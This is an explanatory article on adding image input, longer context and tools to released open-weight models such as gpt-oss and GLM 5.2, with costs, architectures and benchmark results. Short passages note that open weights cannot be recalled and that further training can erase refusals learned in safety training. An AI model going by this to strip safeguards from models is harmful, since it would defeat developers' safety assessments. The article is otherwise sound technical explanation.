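# Adding vision, long context and tool use to released language models

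## What is fixed at release and what can be changed afterwards

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer releases it with support for certain kinds of input, up to a certain length, and for certain tools. Other people can then add abilities. They can connect a text-only model to a network that processes images, increase the length of text it accepts, or write software that lets it search the web and run programs. A retrofit is an ability that someone adds to a released model by training a part, changing a setting or adding software.

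Developers have little control over a model after they release its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

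### How a language model processes text

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The language model then looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has 201,088 tokens in its list and 2,880 numbers in each embedding, so the table holds about 579 million numbers. The later layers handle only vectors of 2,880 numbers, but those vectors don't have to come from the table, so people can add image input by supplying vectors made from images.

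The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The first part, attention, moves information between tokens. The layer computes a query q_i from the vector at position i, and a key k_j and a value v_j from the vector at each position j up to i. The product q_i · k_j, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each query or key, measures how relevant token j is to token i. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights, and the output for token i is the weighted sum of the values. Most current models mark each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in the queries and keys, a method called rotary position embedding, or RoPE. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model is set up to read at once.

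The second part of each layer processes every token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, this part consists of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The larger gpt-oss model has 128 experts in each layer and uses four per token. About 98% of its parameters are in these mixture-of-experts parts, so the model needs memory for 116.8 billion parameters but computes with only 5.1 billion for each token.

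Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers in all these tables and matrices. During pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text and adjusts the weights after each batch to make the correct tokens more likely. Post-training uses much less data and teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length, refuse some requests and call tools. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small dataset, and anyone who has the weights can do it.

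### gpt-oss as released

A model's release configuration is the set of weights, input types, context length, tools and settings with which its developer publishes and assesses it. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, published on 5 August 2025, are a convenient example because OpenAI documented their configuration in some detail. They were the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), they are available under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits modification and commercial use.

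| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Parameters active per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 24 |
| Experts per layer (used per token) | 128 (4) | 32 (4) |
| Input and output | Text | Text |
| Context window | 131,072 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
| Tools | Web browsing, Python, functions that a developer defines | The same |
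| Reasoning effort | Low, medium or high | The same |
| Knowledge cutoff | June 2024 | June 2024 |
| Memory needed to run it | 80GB | 16GB |

The context window is about the length of a novel. The browsing tool lets the model search and open web pages, and the Python tool lets it run code in a session that keeps its state between calls. A developer can describe further functions in a message at the start of a conversation. In each case the model only writes a structured request. A harness, the software around the model, has to execute the request, return the result and control when the process stops. OpenAI published basic harnesses for browsing and Python along with the weights.

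Neither gpt-oss model accepts images. OpenAI trained both on text alone and referred customers who wanted multimodal support to the models it sells through its own servers. It did expect people to alter gpt-oss in other ways, and it advertises *gpt-oss-120b* as fine-tunable on the model's download page.

### What the weights settle and what they leave open

Knowledge is the clearest example of what the weights fix. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, according to a review by Casper and colleagues, and it is hard to remove or substantially change afterwards. Without a browser, gpt-oss-120b correctly answered 16.8% of the roughly four thousand short factual questions in SimpleQA, and changing its settings cannot add missing facts to its weights. This limit applies only to what the model can recall unaided. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with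 almost no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers put a textbook or scientific paper containing the answers into its context.

The tokenizer is also effectively fixed at release. Anyone can write a new one, but each row of the embedding table belongs to a particular token, so the old rows would no longer match and would need retraining. The weights also hold the model's learned attention patterns, which are the tokens it tends to draw on and the distances over which it does so. The architecture limits some of these distances. In gpt-oss, every second layer attends only within a band of 128 tokens, and the other layers carry information across a long document. OpenAI extended those other layers to 131,072 tokens with YaRN, a method of rescaling RoPE, so the published context window was already the result of an extension.

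Position scaling, the tools, the harness and the types of input can all change again after release, but a new type of input needs a trained part to convert it into vectors the model can use. The user alone controls the sampling budget, which is how much text the model can generate to reach its answer. For gpt-oss, one sentence in the system message (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) sets the reasoning effort.

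The choice of effort level and tools can change a model's scores a great deal, even with the same weights. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, OpenAI measured gpt-oss-120b at 50.4% with low effort and no tools, 92.5% with high effort and no tools, and 97.9% with high effort and tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, its scores ranged from 5.2% to 19.0%. The gain depends heavily on the task, and on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, tools added less than one point at high effort. OpenAI had trained the model to work at each effort level, with and without tools, so these figures show how much a user can change the results with the settings available at release. They can't be used to predict the gain from adding an ability the model was never trained for.

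The weights also constrain some choices in the software around them. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on one message format, harmony, and warns that using it correctly is critical to getting the best out of the models. For example, in a conversation of several turns, the harness should delete the reasoning from earlier answers. Developers can build a harness that doesn't do this, but performance may suffer because the models were trained on the format.

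### Three kinds of retrofit

Some retrofits require only a changed setting or added software. Others require training a small added part while the model's original weights stay frozen. The most demanding require further training of the whole model.

By changing settings or adding software, a user can raise the YaRN scaling factor, connect a new tool, replace the harness, or generate many answers and pick the best. These changes require little more than the hardware to run the model. For gpt-oss-20b, that is a computer with 16GB of memory for the model, which a hobbyist can afford. For gpt-oss-120b, it is a single 80GB data-centre GPU, which a user can rent. The work is programming, and longer inputs and outputs add to the running costs.

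Training a small part costs more, but often surprisingly little. For image input the part is a projector, a small network that maps image features into the language model's embedding space, as in LLaVA, an image-reading model of 2023. For a change of behaviour it is usually a LoRA adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, which stands for low-rank adaptation, proposed leaving each weight matrix W as it is and adding to it the product of two thin matrices:

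W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number that the user chooses. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as released. Because r is much smaller than d and k, A and B together contain far fewer numbers than W. Hu and colleagues tried the method on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Each of its attention matrices is 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers, while A and B at rank 4 have 98,304 in total. The memory needed for training fell from 1.2TB to 350GB, and the file saved for each new version shrank from 350GB to 35MB. After training, the user can add BA to W, so that the altered model runs as fast as the original, or subtract it later to restore the original.

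In *Fine-tuning a Multilingual Reasoner with Hugging Face*, Beeching, Gallouédec and Tunstall changed how gpt-oss-20b chooses the language it reasons in. The released model reasons in English even when the question is in Spanish. They trained a rank-8 adapter on 1,000 examples of reasoning in several languages, after which a line in the system message could set the reasoning language. Training took about 18 minutes on one 80GB Nvidia H100 GPU. The tutorial has a few sample outputs and no benchmark, so it is better evidence of the compute required than of the quality of the results.

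Training an adapter for gpt-oss takes more memory than running the model. OpenAI compressed most of the weights to about four bits each, and the tutorial expands them to 16 bits before training, so the smaller model's 20.9 billion parameters take up about 42GB. This is consistent with the *GPT-OSS* guide for LLaMA-Factory, a popular fine-tuning program, which calls for a GPU with more than 44GB. The larger model would take up about 234GB, and Databricks' *Fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B model using distributed training* uses eight H100s to train an adapter for it. A university group or a small company can rent a machine like that for a day.

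Training all of a model's weights takes much more memory than running the model. For every weight, the computer must also hold a gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weight) and running averages of past gradients, often at higher precision than the weight itself. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a rule of thumb that full fine-tuning takes about ten times as many accelerators as running the same model. The ratio would probably be higher for gpt-oss-120b, because its released weights are compressed. With 16-bit weights and 32-bit values for the gradient and two averages, training it would take about 1.6TB, or more than twenty 80GB GPUs, before any working memory.

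How long a cluster must run to retrain a model depends on the aim. The published material on gpt-oss gives no actual cost for heavy retraining. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with expert staff and a seven-figure dollar computing budget, enough for substantial further training but not for building an equivalent model from scratch. The original training run of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, or about thirty years on an eight-GPU machine. Extensive retraining of a large model is therefore mostly limited to companies, governments and well-funded laboratories, while many others can do a short full fine-tune of a small model.

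Researchers disagree about how much performance is lost by training adapters instead of the full model. Thinking Machines compared adapters of ranks 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, adapters of sufficient rank learned as well as full fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the only signal is whether the answer was right, even rank 1 was enough. The company attributes this to how little information such training conveys. 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an eight-billion-parameter model has three million parameters. Adapters fell behind when the dataset was too large for their capacity. They also did worse when applied only to the attention matrices, where Hu and colleagues had put them.

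In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) object to calling the two methods equivalent, because they found that the resulting weight matrices have very different structures. Models trained by the two methods can still score alike on the task they were trained for, but they may differ on other tasks. For retrofits, the evidence supports the view that training a small set of weights is often enough to teach a new format or habit, but is a poorer substitute for full fine-tuning when the new ability has to come from a very large body of data.

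The same ability can sometimes be added with or without further training. A longer context window may need only a new scaling factor, or the model may need training on long documents to use it well. A model that has learned to write function calls can be given a new tool through software, but other models may need fine-tuning first. A text-only model can respond to images without any training if the harness passes them to a separate captioning program and returns a description, though the model then has only the description to work from.

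### The distance from what was assessed

A developer's safety findings apply to the configurations it tested. For gpt-oss, OpenAI tested the release configuration and also versions of the larger model that it had fine-tuned as an attacker might, but those versions still took only text. In its biology results, OpenAI remarks that the text-only architecture "inherently limits applicability in visually-dependent laboratory contexts". That is true of the model as published, but an outsider can try to remove the limit by adding a vision encoder and a projector. More broadly, Casper and colleagues argue that longer reasoning and fine-tuning on a few examples have lifted models well above their advertised capabilities, and that nobody yet understands such gaps well for open-weight models. How much do image input, a longer context window and new tools, alone or together, change a model from the version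 its developer assessed?

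## How a vision adapter works

A vision adapter lets a language model respond to images by connecting it to a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into a list of feature vectors. The combined system, called a vision-language model, takes images and text and produces text. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built the best-known early example, LLaVA, from two released models, OpenAI's vision encoder CLIP and Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA. Researchers call this late fusion because developers join the two networks after each has finished its own training. The alternative is native training, in which a developer includes images in pretraining.

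### From an image to a row of tokens

CLIP cuts an image into square patches and computes one feature vector for each. CLIP has attention layers of its own, so each patch's vector also reflects the rest of the image. Call the whole set of vectors Z. Each vector in Z has 1,024 numbers, whereas the embeddings in the seven-billion-parameter Vicuna have 4,096, so the language model can't take them directly. LLaVA's projector is a single matrix W with 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns, which converts every patch vector to the right length:

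H = WZ

The software then inserts the vectors in H into the sequence of word embeddings, before or after the user's question. The language model handles them like any other tokens, so attention can pass information from the patches to later words.

Training uses next-token prediction, but only the answer counts towards the loss. For an answer with tokens x_1, x_2 and so on, training raises the product

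p(x_1 | image, question) × p(x_2 | image, question, x_1) × …

The model is trained to predict only the answer, not the patch vectors or the question. Suppose the correct answer is that a hydrant is red, and the model gives the word "red" a low probability. The gradient passes back through the language model's layers to W, and the next update changes W so that the hydrant's patches make "red" more likely. This works even when the language model's weights are frozen.

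LLaVA-1.5 is the starting point for most later work. It replaces the single matrix with a two-layer network and uses a version of CLIP that takes images 336 pixels square, as Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues describe in *LLaVA-MORE* (2025). Each patch is 14 pixels square, so there are 336 / 14 = 24 patches along each side and 24 × 24 = 576 in total. The image therefore takes up 576 tokens of the context window, about as much as a page of text. Doubling each side to 672 pixels would quadruple this to 2,304 tokens.

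The projector in LLaVA-1.5-7B takes vectors of 1,024 numbers, expands them to 4,096, and then maps those to another 4,096. Counting the weights and one offset for each output gives:

- First layer: 1,024 × 4,096 + 4,096 = 4,198,400
- Second layer: 4,096 × 4,096 + 4,096 = 16,781,312
- Total: 20,979,712

The projector has about 21 million parameters, or 0.3% of the model, and takes up 42MB at 16 bits per parameter. A projector of the same design for gpt-oss-120b, which has shorter embeddings, would have about 11 million.

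### The two training stages

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages on one machine with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts trained | Projector | Projector and language model |
| Examples | 595,000 captioned images | 158,000 instructions with answers |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 3 |
| Learning rate | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
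| Training time | Up to 4 hours | Up to 10 hours |

The first stage teaches the projector to produce vectors that the language model can use. Each example contains an image and a request such as "Describe the image concisely", and the answer is the image's original caption. Liu and colleagues compare this to training a tokenizer for images. The second stage teaches the whole system to answer questions and follow instructions about images. The two stages together took about 112 GPU-hours. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 captioned images in the first stage and 665,000 instruction examples in the second.

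The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was a hundred times higher in the first stage. A new projector starts from random numbers and needs large updates, but updates that large could ruin a trained language model. *IAA* (2024), a paper on a different adapter for Llama 3 8B, reports that training the projector together with new layers inside the language model required the lower rate to keep the loss from overflowing. Without a separate first stage, the projector learned less well, and the score on MME, a broad test of image perception, fell from 1,582 to 1,512. When Liu and colleagues skipped the first stage and trained directly on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accuracy also fell, from 90.9% to 85.8%.

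The second stage, instruction training, matters more for conversation. On a set of 90 questions about 30 photographs, LLaVA scored 85.1 after both stages and 21.5 without instruction training. These scores are percentages of the score of text-only GPT-4, which answered the same questions from written descriptions of the photographs. GPT-4 also judged the answers, again using only the descriptions. The scores are therefore good evidence that instruction training improved the answers, but weaker evidence of how accurately LLaVA perceives an image.

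### How a text-only model wrote the training data

Few datasets of conversations about images existed in 2023, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write one. The version they used accepted only text, so for each photograph they gave it several human-written captions and a list of the objects in the picture, with the coordinates of a box around each one. The photographs came from COCO, a public collection that already included these captions and boxes. They prompted GPT-4 to write as if it were looking at the image and to ask only questions with definite answers. The only new material people had to write was a few examples for GPT-4 to imitate.

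One photograph shows people loading luggage into a black car in an underground car park. GPT-4 used the captions and boxes to write a conversation about the type of vehicle and where it was parked, a long description of the scene, and a reasoning question about the challenges the people faced. The full dataset has 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions. Training on all three types gave a score of 85.1, compared with 73.8 for training on the conversations alone.

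This method is cheap, but GPT-4 could only guess at anything the labels left out. If GPT-4 added a plausible detail to a description, LLaVA would learn to state such details without evidence in the image. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

### Other ways to connect an encoder

A projector turns every patch into a token. BLIP-2, a system from 2023, instead uses a query transformer, a small network with a fixed set of learned query vectors that collect information from the patches through attention. The frozen language model receives only the outputs for these queries, so the number of image tokens stays the same however many patches there are.

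BLIP-2 trained on 129 million image-text pairs, about a hundred times as many examples as LLaVA-1.5. *Vision as LoRA* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists BLIP-2's score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, as 42.5, against 58.2 for LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-1.5 also had instruction data and a trainable language model, so the difference doesn't prove that a projector is the better connector. InstructBLIP, which keeps the query transformer and adds instruction data, scored 50.7 with a language model the same size as BLIP-2's.

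Flamingo, which DeepMind published in 2022, adds new cross-attention layers between the language model's own layers instead of putting image vectors in the text sequence. In these new layers, the text tokens supply the queries, and the image features supply the keys and values. A learned gate scales the result before the layer adds it to the text vectors, so a gate of zero leaves the original computation unchanged. According to *IAA*, such layers need a great deal of training data and the results have been disappointing. OpenFlamingo, an open reproduction, trained on about three billion examples and scored 5.7 on the multiple-choice image test MMBench, where LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 66.5. However, OpenFlamingo had no instruction training on images, so it may have failed some questions because it didn't answer in the required form.

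The design in *IAA*, the Inner-Adaptor Architecture, adds whole layers to a frozen language model. Each new layer begins as a copy of the layer before it, and then trains on image data:

output = new layer(frozen layer(input))

Requests with images go through both the frozen and the new layers, while text-only requests use only the original model. With eight new layers and the same 1.2 million examples, this design scored 69.9 on MMBench, compared with 68.9 for a LLaVA-style model built on Llama 3 8B, whose language model changed in training. Good image performance therefore doesn't require changing the original weights, although it may require more new parameters than a projector has. The extra layers raised the average response time on one test from 0.103 to 0.124 seconds.

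Vision as LoRA produces a model with no separate vision encoder. Wang and colleagues feed image patches through an embedding layer of about six million parameters and train LoRA adapters inside Qwen2.5-7B so that the language model processes the images itself. During training, they push the vectors in each of the model's early layers towards those in the matching layer of a vision encoder. They let image patches attend to one another in both directions, whereas text tokens attend only to earlier ones. After training, they merge the adapters into the language model's weights, so the finished model is barely larger than the original.

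These adapters are large. At rank 1,024, Wang and colleagues trained about two billion parameters on roughly 30 million captioned images and 6.4 million text examples. They then fine-tuned the whole merged model on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data. For comparison, they applied the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 recipe to the same language model with the encoder attached. The encoder-free version scored slightly lower on most tests, including 76.0 against 82.3 on a general test of questions about photographs and 56.3 against 59.2 on TextVQA. It did better on science diagrams. It was much worse at recognising celebrities, landmarks, artworks and film posters, which Wang and colleagues attribute to gaps in their training images.

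### Why a small projector is enough

The difference in data between LLaVA-1.5 and Vision as LoRA suggests why a projector with 21 million parameters can be enough. Most of the learning has already happened in the encoder. CLIP was trained to give an image a vector close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions, so its features already separate many of the things people mention when they describe pictures. The language model already has knowledge about those things, so the projector only has to translate the image features into a form the language model can use.

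LLaVA's unexpected ability to recognize Elon Musk fits this account. It could name him in a photograph and in a joke picture of him dressed as a dog, although he appeared in neither stage of its training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's own training data probably included pictures of him. LLaVA could also read text in images, although its training data rarely covered this.

In *LangBridge*, Liao, Niu and colleagues (2025) studied what the projector learns by taking the projected vector for a patch at several points in training and finding the word embeddings in the language model's vocabulary closest to it in direction. Early on, the nearest words for a picture of apples included "numerous" and "Arts". By the end, they included "five" and "Green Apple". The published examples cover only a few images, but Liao and colleagues also built an adapter on the same principle, which represents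 each patch as a weighted sum of the embeddings of 19,200 common words. After training it with a language model of half a billion parameters, they could reuse it with models of 8 and 14 billion parameters and lose little performance. They still fine-tuned the larger models on image instructions, which may have corrected some of the mismatch between the adapter and those models.

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Pre-Alignment for VLMs*, argue that the translation is much less complete. They measured the gap between image vectors and text vectors by comparing the centres and shapes of the two distributions. In a standard LLaVA-style model, the gap is large in the early layers, and the language model's layers have to close it. In their view, this wastes layers that could do more useful work, and the changes needed to close the gap damage the model's text abilities.

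Yu and colleagues put a small vision-language model between the encoder and the main language model. Images first passed through the layers of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and reached the main model in a form much closer to text. With the same training data, average scores on eight image benchmarks rose by 1.9 points for a 4-billion-parameter main model and by 3.0 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. The small model's language pretraining was essential. When the researchers replaced its weights with random ones, the system did far worse than the ordinary LLaVA design. Enlarging the projector to the same number of parameters, instead of adding the small model, lowered the average over eleven benchmarks from 49.6 to 34.1.

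The two sets of findings are compatible because a patch vector can be closer in direction to "apple" than to any other word even when the image vectors as a group lie far from the text vectors. The projector seems to get the meaning roughly right, and the language model's early layers then refine it. A small projector is enough for a useful system, but the gains from the extra model show that a better connector is possible. They also show that a bigger projector won't necessarily help.

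### Lost detail and invented objects

The language model can use only the information that the encoder keeps. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to fit within 336 by 336 pixels. A screenshot 1,920 pixels wide becomes 5.7 times smaller in each direction, so a letter 12 pixels high becomes unreadable at about two pixels high. Liu and colleagues had already noted that the first LLaVA would need higher-resolution images to identify a brand of yogurt in a full refrigerator. Later systems often cut a large image into tiles and encode each one separately, which preserves more detail but multiplies the number of tokens.

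A better language model does little to improve the reading of small print. Cocchi and colleagues repeated the LLaVA-1.5 recipe with newer language models and the same CLIP encoder. Replacing Vicuna with Llama 3.1 8B raised the score on ScienceQA from 69.0 to 76.3 and on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, from 34.2 to 39.4. On TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, the score rose only from 58.2 to 58.4. Gemma 2 9B did somewhat better, at 60.7. Much of the gain from a stronger language model therefore seems to come from knowledge and reasoning.

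Scores on such tests can also overstate how well a model uses the image. GPT-4, given only the text, correctly answered 70.8% of the ScienceQA questions that came with a picture. LLaVA scored 88.0% on the same questions, so a large part of its score could have come from general knowledge and the wording of the questions. The difference between a model's scores with and without the image is a better measure of what the retrofit adds.

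Vision-language models also describe objects that are not there. When Liu and colleagues asked LLaVA whether a refrigerator contained strawberry-flavoured yogurt, it answered yes, though the refrigerator held strawberries and yogurt of other kinds. They suggest that the model sometimes treats an image as a "bag of patches", recognising the parts without working out how they relate. The POPE benchmark measures this kind of error with 8,910 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. In a comparison by Cocchi and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 85.6, and the versions with Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 9B scored 85.1 and 86.8. Guessing would get about half the answers right. These models do much better, but they still make too many mistakes for tasks in which a single invented object matters.

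### Loss of text ability

When the second stage changes the language model's weights, the model can become worse at tasks that don't involve images. *IAA* compares the unchanged Llama 3 8B with a LLaVA-style model that a separate project built from it using 1.2 million examples. The figures for the unchanged model come from the Inner-Adaptor Architecture's text-only route, which uses only the original weights.

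| Text-only test | Original weights | After visual training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions across many subjects) | 68.4 | 55.8 | −12.6 |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 51.3 | 40.5 | −10.8 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 52.8 | 44.6 | −8.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 59.2 | 38.4 | −20.8 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 27.8 | 12.3 | −15.5 |

These are large losses for a short training run. *IAA* attributes them to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one kind of data overwrites what a network learned from another. It reports the same result after applying the LLaVA-1.5 recipe to Qwen2, a different family of models. LLaVA's data includes some text-only examples, but evidently not enough to prevent the loss.

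Newer models have the same problem. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the standard design, and its score on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 84.8 to 36.4. Its score on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, fell from 77.3 to 66.0. For Qwen3-32B they trained LoRA adapters instead of the full weights, and the MATH-500 score still fell from 88.6 to 44.4, so training few parameters does not guarantee that a model will keep its old abilities. Their extra vision-language model reduced the average drop in score over three text benchmarks by a third for Qwen3-4B and a fifth for Qwen3-32B.

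Some of the lost performance may come from models learning to give shorter answers. Most answers in visual instruction data are short, and *IAA* reports that LLaVA-style models give noticeably shorter replies to ordinary text questions. A model that has learned to answer briefly will do badly on problems that need long working, even if it has forgotten little. This would help explain why Qwen3-4B lost 48 points on competition mathematics and only 11 on MMLU-Redux. It explains the drop on MMLU less well, because those questions are multiple-choice and the answers can be short.

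Developers can limit the damage by mixing more text into the training data. DeepSeek-VL kept text at 70% of the total, which required considerably more training. Freezing the language model avoids the problem entirely for text-only requests, because they then run on exactly the model that was released. Unfreezing it can alter any behaviour stored in the weights, including refusals learned in safety training.

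Users of an open-weight model can also keep both versions, using the original for text and the retrained one for images. The main drawback is the extra memory. *IAA* estimates that a text model, a general image model and a third model for locating objects in images would together need about 50GB on one GPU, while its own design, which uses one frozen language model for all three jobs, needs about 30GB.

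## Vision added to gpt-oss and GLM 5.2

Several groups have added image input to gpt-oss and to GLM 5.2, a much larger text-only model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The most thorough project retrained all of gpt-oss-20b on hundreds of billions of tokens, while one hobbyist spent about $20 over a weekend. The company Baseten trained only a projector for GLM 5.2 and reported a score close to that of a small commercial model.

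### A fully retrained gpt-oss-20b

The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a version of gpt-oss-20b with vision in August 2025, the same month OpenAI released the original. It belongs to the InternVL3.5 family, whose other members use Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) connected gpt-oss-20b to a 300-million-parameter vision encoder through a small projector, as in LLaVA, and then trained all 21.2 billion parameters.

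They trained the family on about 250 billion tokens of text and images, and then on 130 billion tokens of higher-quality examples, some of which taught the models to reason about images and operate software. Reinforcement learning came last. After a cheap round on about 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers, the model wrote a group of new answers to each of about 70,000 questions. Each answer i earned a reward r_i, which the training program converted into an advantage:

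A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer to a question earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from it. Wang and colleagues therefore had good reason to choose many questions that were answered correctly in 20% to 80% of earlier attempts.

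| Test | gpt-oss-20b version | Qwen3-30B version |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU (university-level questions with images) | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 78.0 | 80.9 |
| DocVQA (questions about documents) | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| CharXiv (reasoning about charts in scientific papers) | 38.2 | 48.0 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 89.4 | 89.6 |
| ScreenSpot-v2 (finding items on a screen) | 87.6 | 87.3 |
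| OSWorld-G (a harder test of the same kind) | 38.2 | 42.4 |
| WindowsAgentArena (tasks in Windows) | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| WebArena-Lite-v2 (tasks on websites) | 9.5 | 10.4 |

The model's MMMU score of 72.6 equals the score Wang and colleagues list for GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the series OpenAI launched that same month. The full GPT-5 scored 81.8. Over seven tests of visual reasoning, the model averaged 56.0 and GPT-5 nano averaged 62.4.

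The Qwen3 version did better on most tests, but Qwen3-30B has nearly 50% more parameters than gpt-oss-20b, so the gap doesn't show that gpt-oss is harder to adapt. In September 2025, Chou, Chen and colleagues, from three American universities and Amazon, ran both models on MMMU with identical settings to compare their accuracy, the length of their reasoning and the kinds of errors they made. They removed repetition loops and malformed answers before comparing the outputs, so their results may overstate how reliable either model is in ordinary use. They also released a dataset of long reasoning about images for people adding vision to gpt-oss.

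The InternVL3.5 models seem to have kept their text ability, unlike the LLaVA-style models that lost so much of theirs. Qwen3-30B's average over 16 text benchmarks rose from 77.8 to 82.0 after visual training. Wang and colleagues credit the reinforcement learning and the large share of text in their data. Part of the gain may come from how they tested the original model, since it scored only 59.0 on MATH but 83.3 on the harder AIME 2024 math competition. On Natural Questions, which tests factual recall, the score fell from 42.5 to 36.7. They published no such comparison for gpt-oss-20b.

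### Two builds with gpt-oss frozen

Other builders left gpt-oss's weights unchanged, which costs much less, but their results are weaker. To build *vision-gpt-oss-120b*, a 2026 model on Hugging Face, autotrust took a vision encoder from another system and trained only the connector between it and gpt-oss-120b. The connector maps vectors of 5,376 numbers to 8,192 and then to 2,880, so it has about 68 million parameters. The training questions covered documents, charts, science diagrams and photographs, and another model helped produce the answers.

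The resulting model scored 43.7% on the 900 questions of the MMMU validation set, 29 points below the InternVL3.5 version of the smaller gpt-oss model and only about four points above the LLaVA-style model that Cocchi and colleagues built on Llama 3.1 8B. A strong language model evidently doesn't guarantee good answers about images. The gpt-oss projects also used different encoders and data, so freezing the language model may not explain the whole gap.

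The hobby project, *gpt-oss-vl-exp*, connects gpt-oss-20b to an encoder from Google. Its builder, a Hugging Face user called NotHereNorThere, trained an adapter with 16.5 million parameters, then added LoRA adapters with another 8 million to the language model's attention layers. Together, these 24.5 million parameters make up 0.12% of the system. All the training, including failed launches, took about seven hours on one rented A100 GPU and cost around $20. A coding agent wrote the software for another 40 cents.

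The model got about 40% of its builder's 24 test questions right. With so few questions, its true accuracy on similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. It read the name "Sultan" from a classroom whiteboard and identified a map of the United States, but it called an orange cat a pig or a rabbit and described an orange sunset as blue. The builder concludes that the model gets the gist of an image but does badly on the details, and blames training data made up largely of diagrams.

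### Baseten's projector for GLM 5.2

In July 2026, Baseten, which hosts AI models for paying customers, published *GLM 5.2 With Vision*, which describes an attempt to add image input to GLM 5.2 without affecting its text abilities. GLM 5.2 has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token. Z.AI also has its own vision model, GLM-5V-Turbo, but The Decoder reported at its launch that customers could use it only through Z.AI's servers.

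The encoder came from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight vision-language model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so it already worked well with a large language model. The encoder has 466 million parameters, and Moonshot had developed it from one that Google trained in 2023. Baseten kept both the encoder and GLM 5.2 frozen.

According to the download page, Baseten's *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, the projector merges each square of four patches into one token. Each patch has 1,152 numbers, so the merged vector has 4 × 1,152 = 4,608. One layer maps this to another 4,608 numbers, and the next maps those to the 6,144 in a GLM embedding. Leaving out small offsets, the number of parameters is:

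4,608 × 4,608 + 4,608 × 6,144 ≈ 49.5 million

This is about 1/15,000 the size of the language model. A large image can take up 4,096 tokens, about seven times as many as in LLaVA-1.5, so the encoder can pass on much finer detail.

#### The sudden fall in loss

Baseten first trained the projector on 66,000 public images with short questions and answers. Each step used 64 examples, and one pass through the data took 1,035 steps. The loss dropped sharply at around step 900. Baseten interprets this as the point when the projector learned to align the image features with GLM's embeddings.

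Baseten calls the drop grokking, a word researchers usually use for a model that memorises its training data and only much later starts to do well on new examples. But this drop came before the end of the first pass through the data, so repeated training on the same examples can't explain it. More likely, the language model can't use the vectors from an untrained projector and has to predict the answer from the question alone. Small changes to the projector would hardly help until the model can begin to use its output, and after that the training signal would become much clearer.

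Baseten saw the drop only when it used short answers. Its hypothesis is that a long description contains many words that GLM would not have chosen, which keep the loss high even if the model sees the image perfectly. By contrast, if the correct answer is "red", most of the loss depends on whether the model can see the colour. Baseten published no experiment that isolates the cause. LLaVA's projector did learn from captions, though it had nine times as many images.

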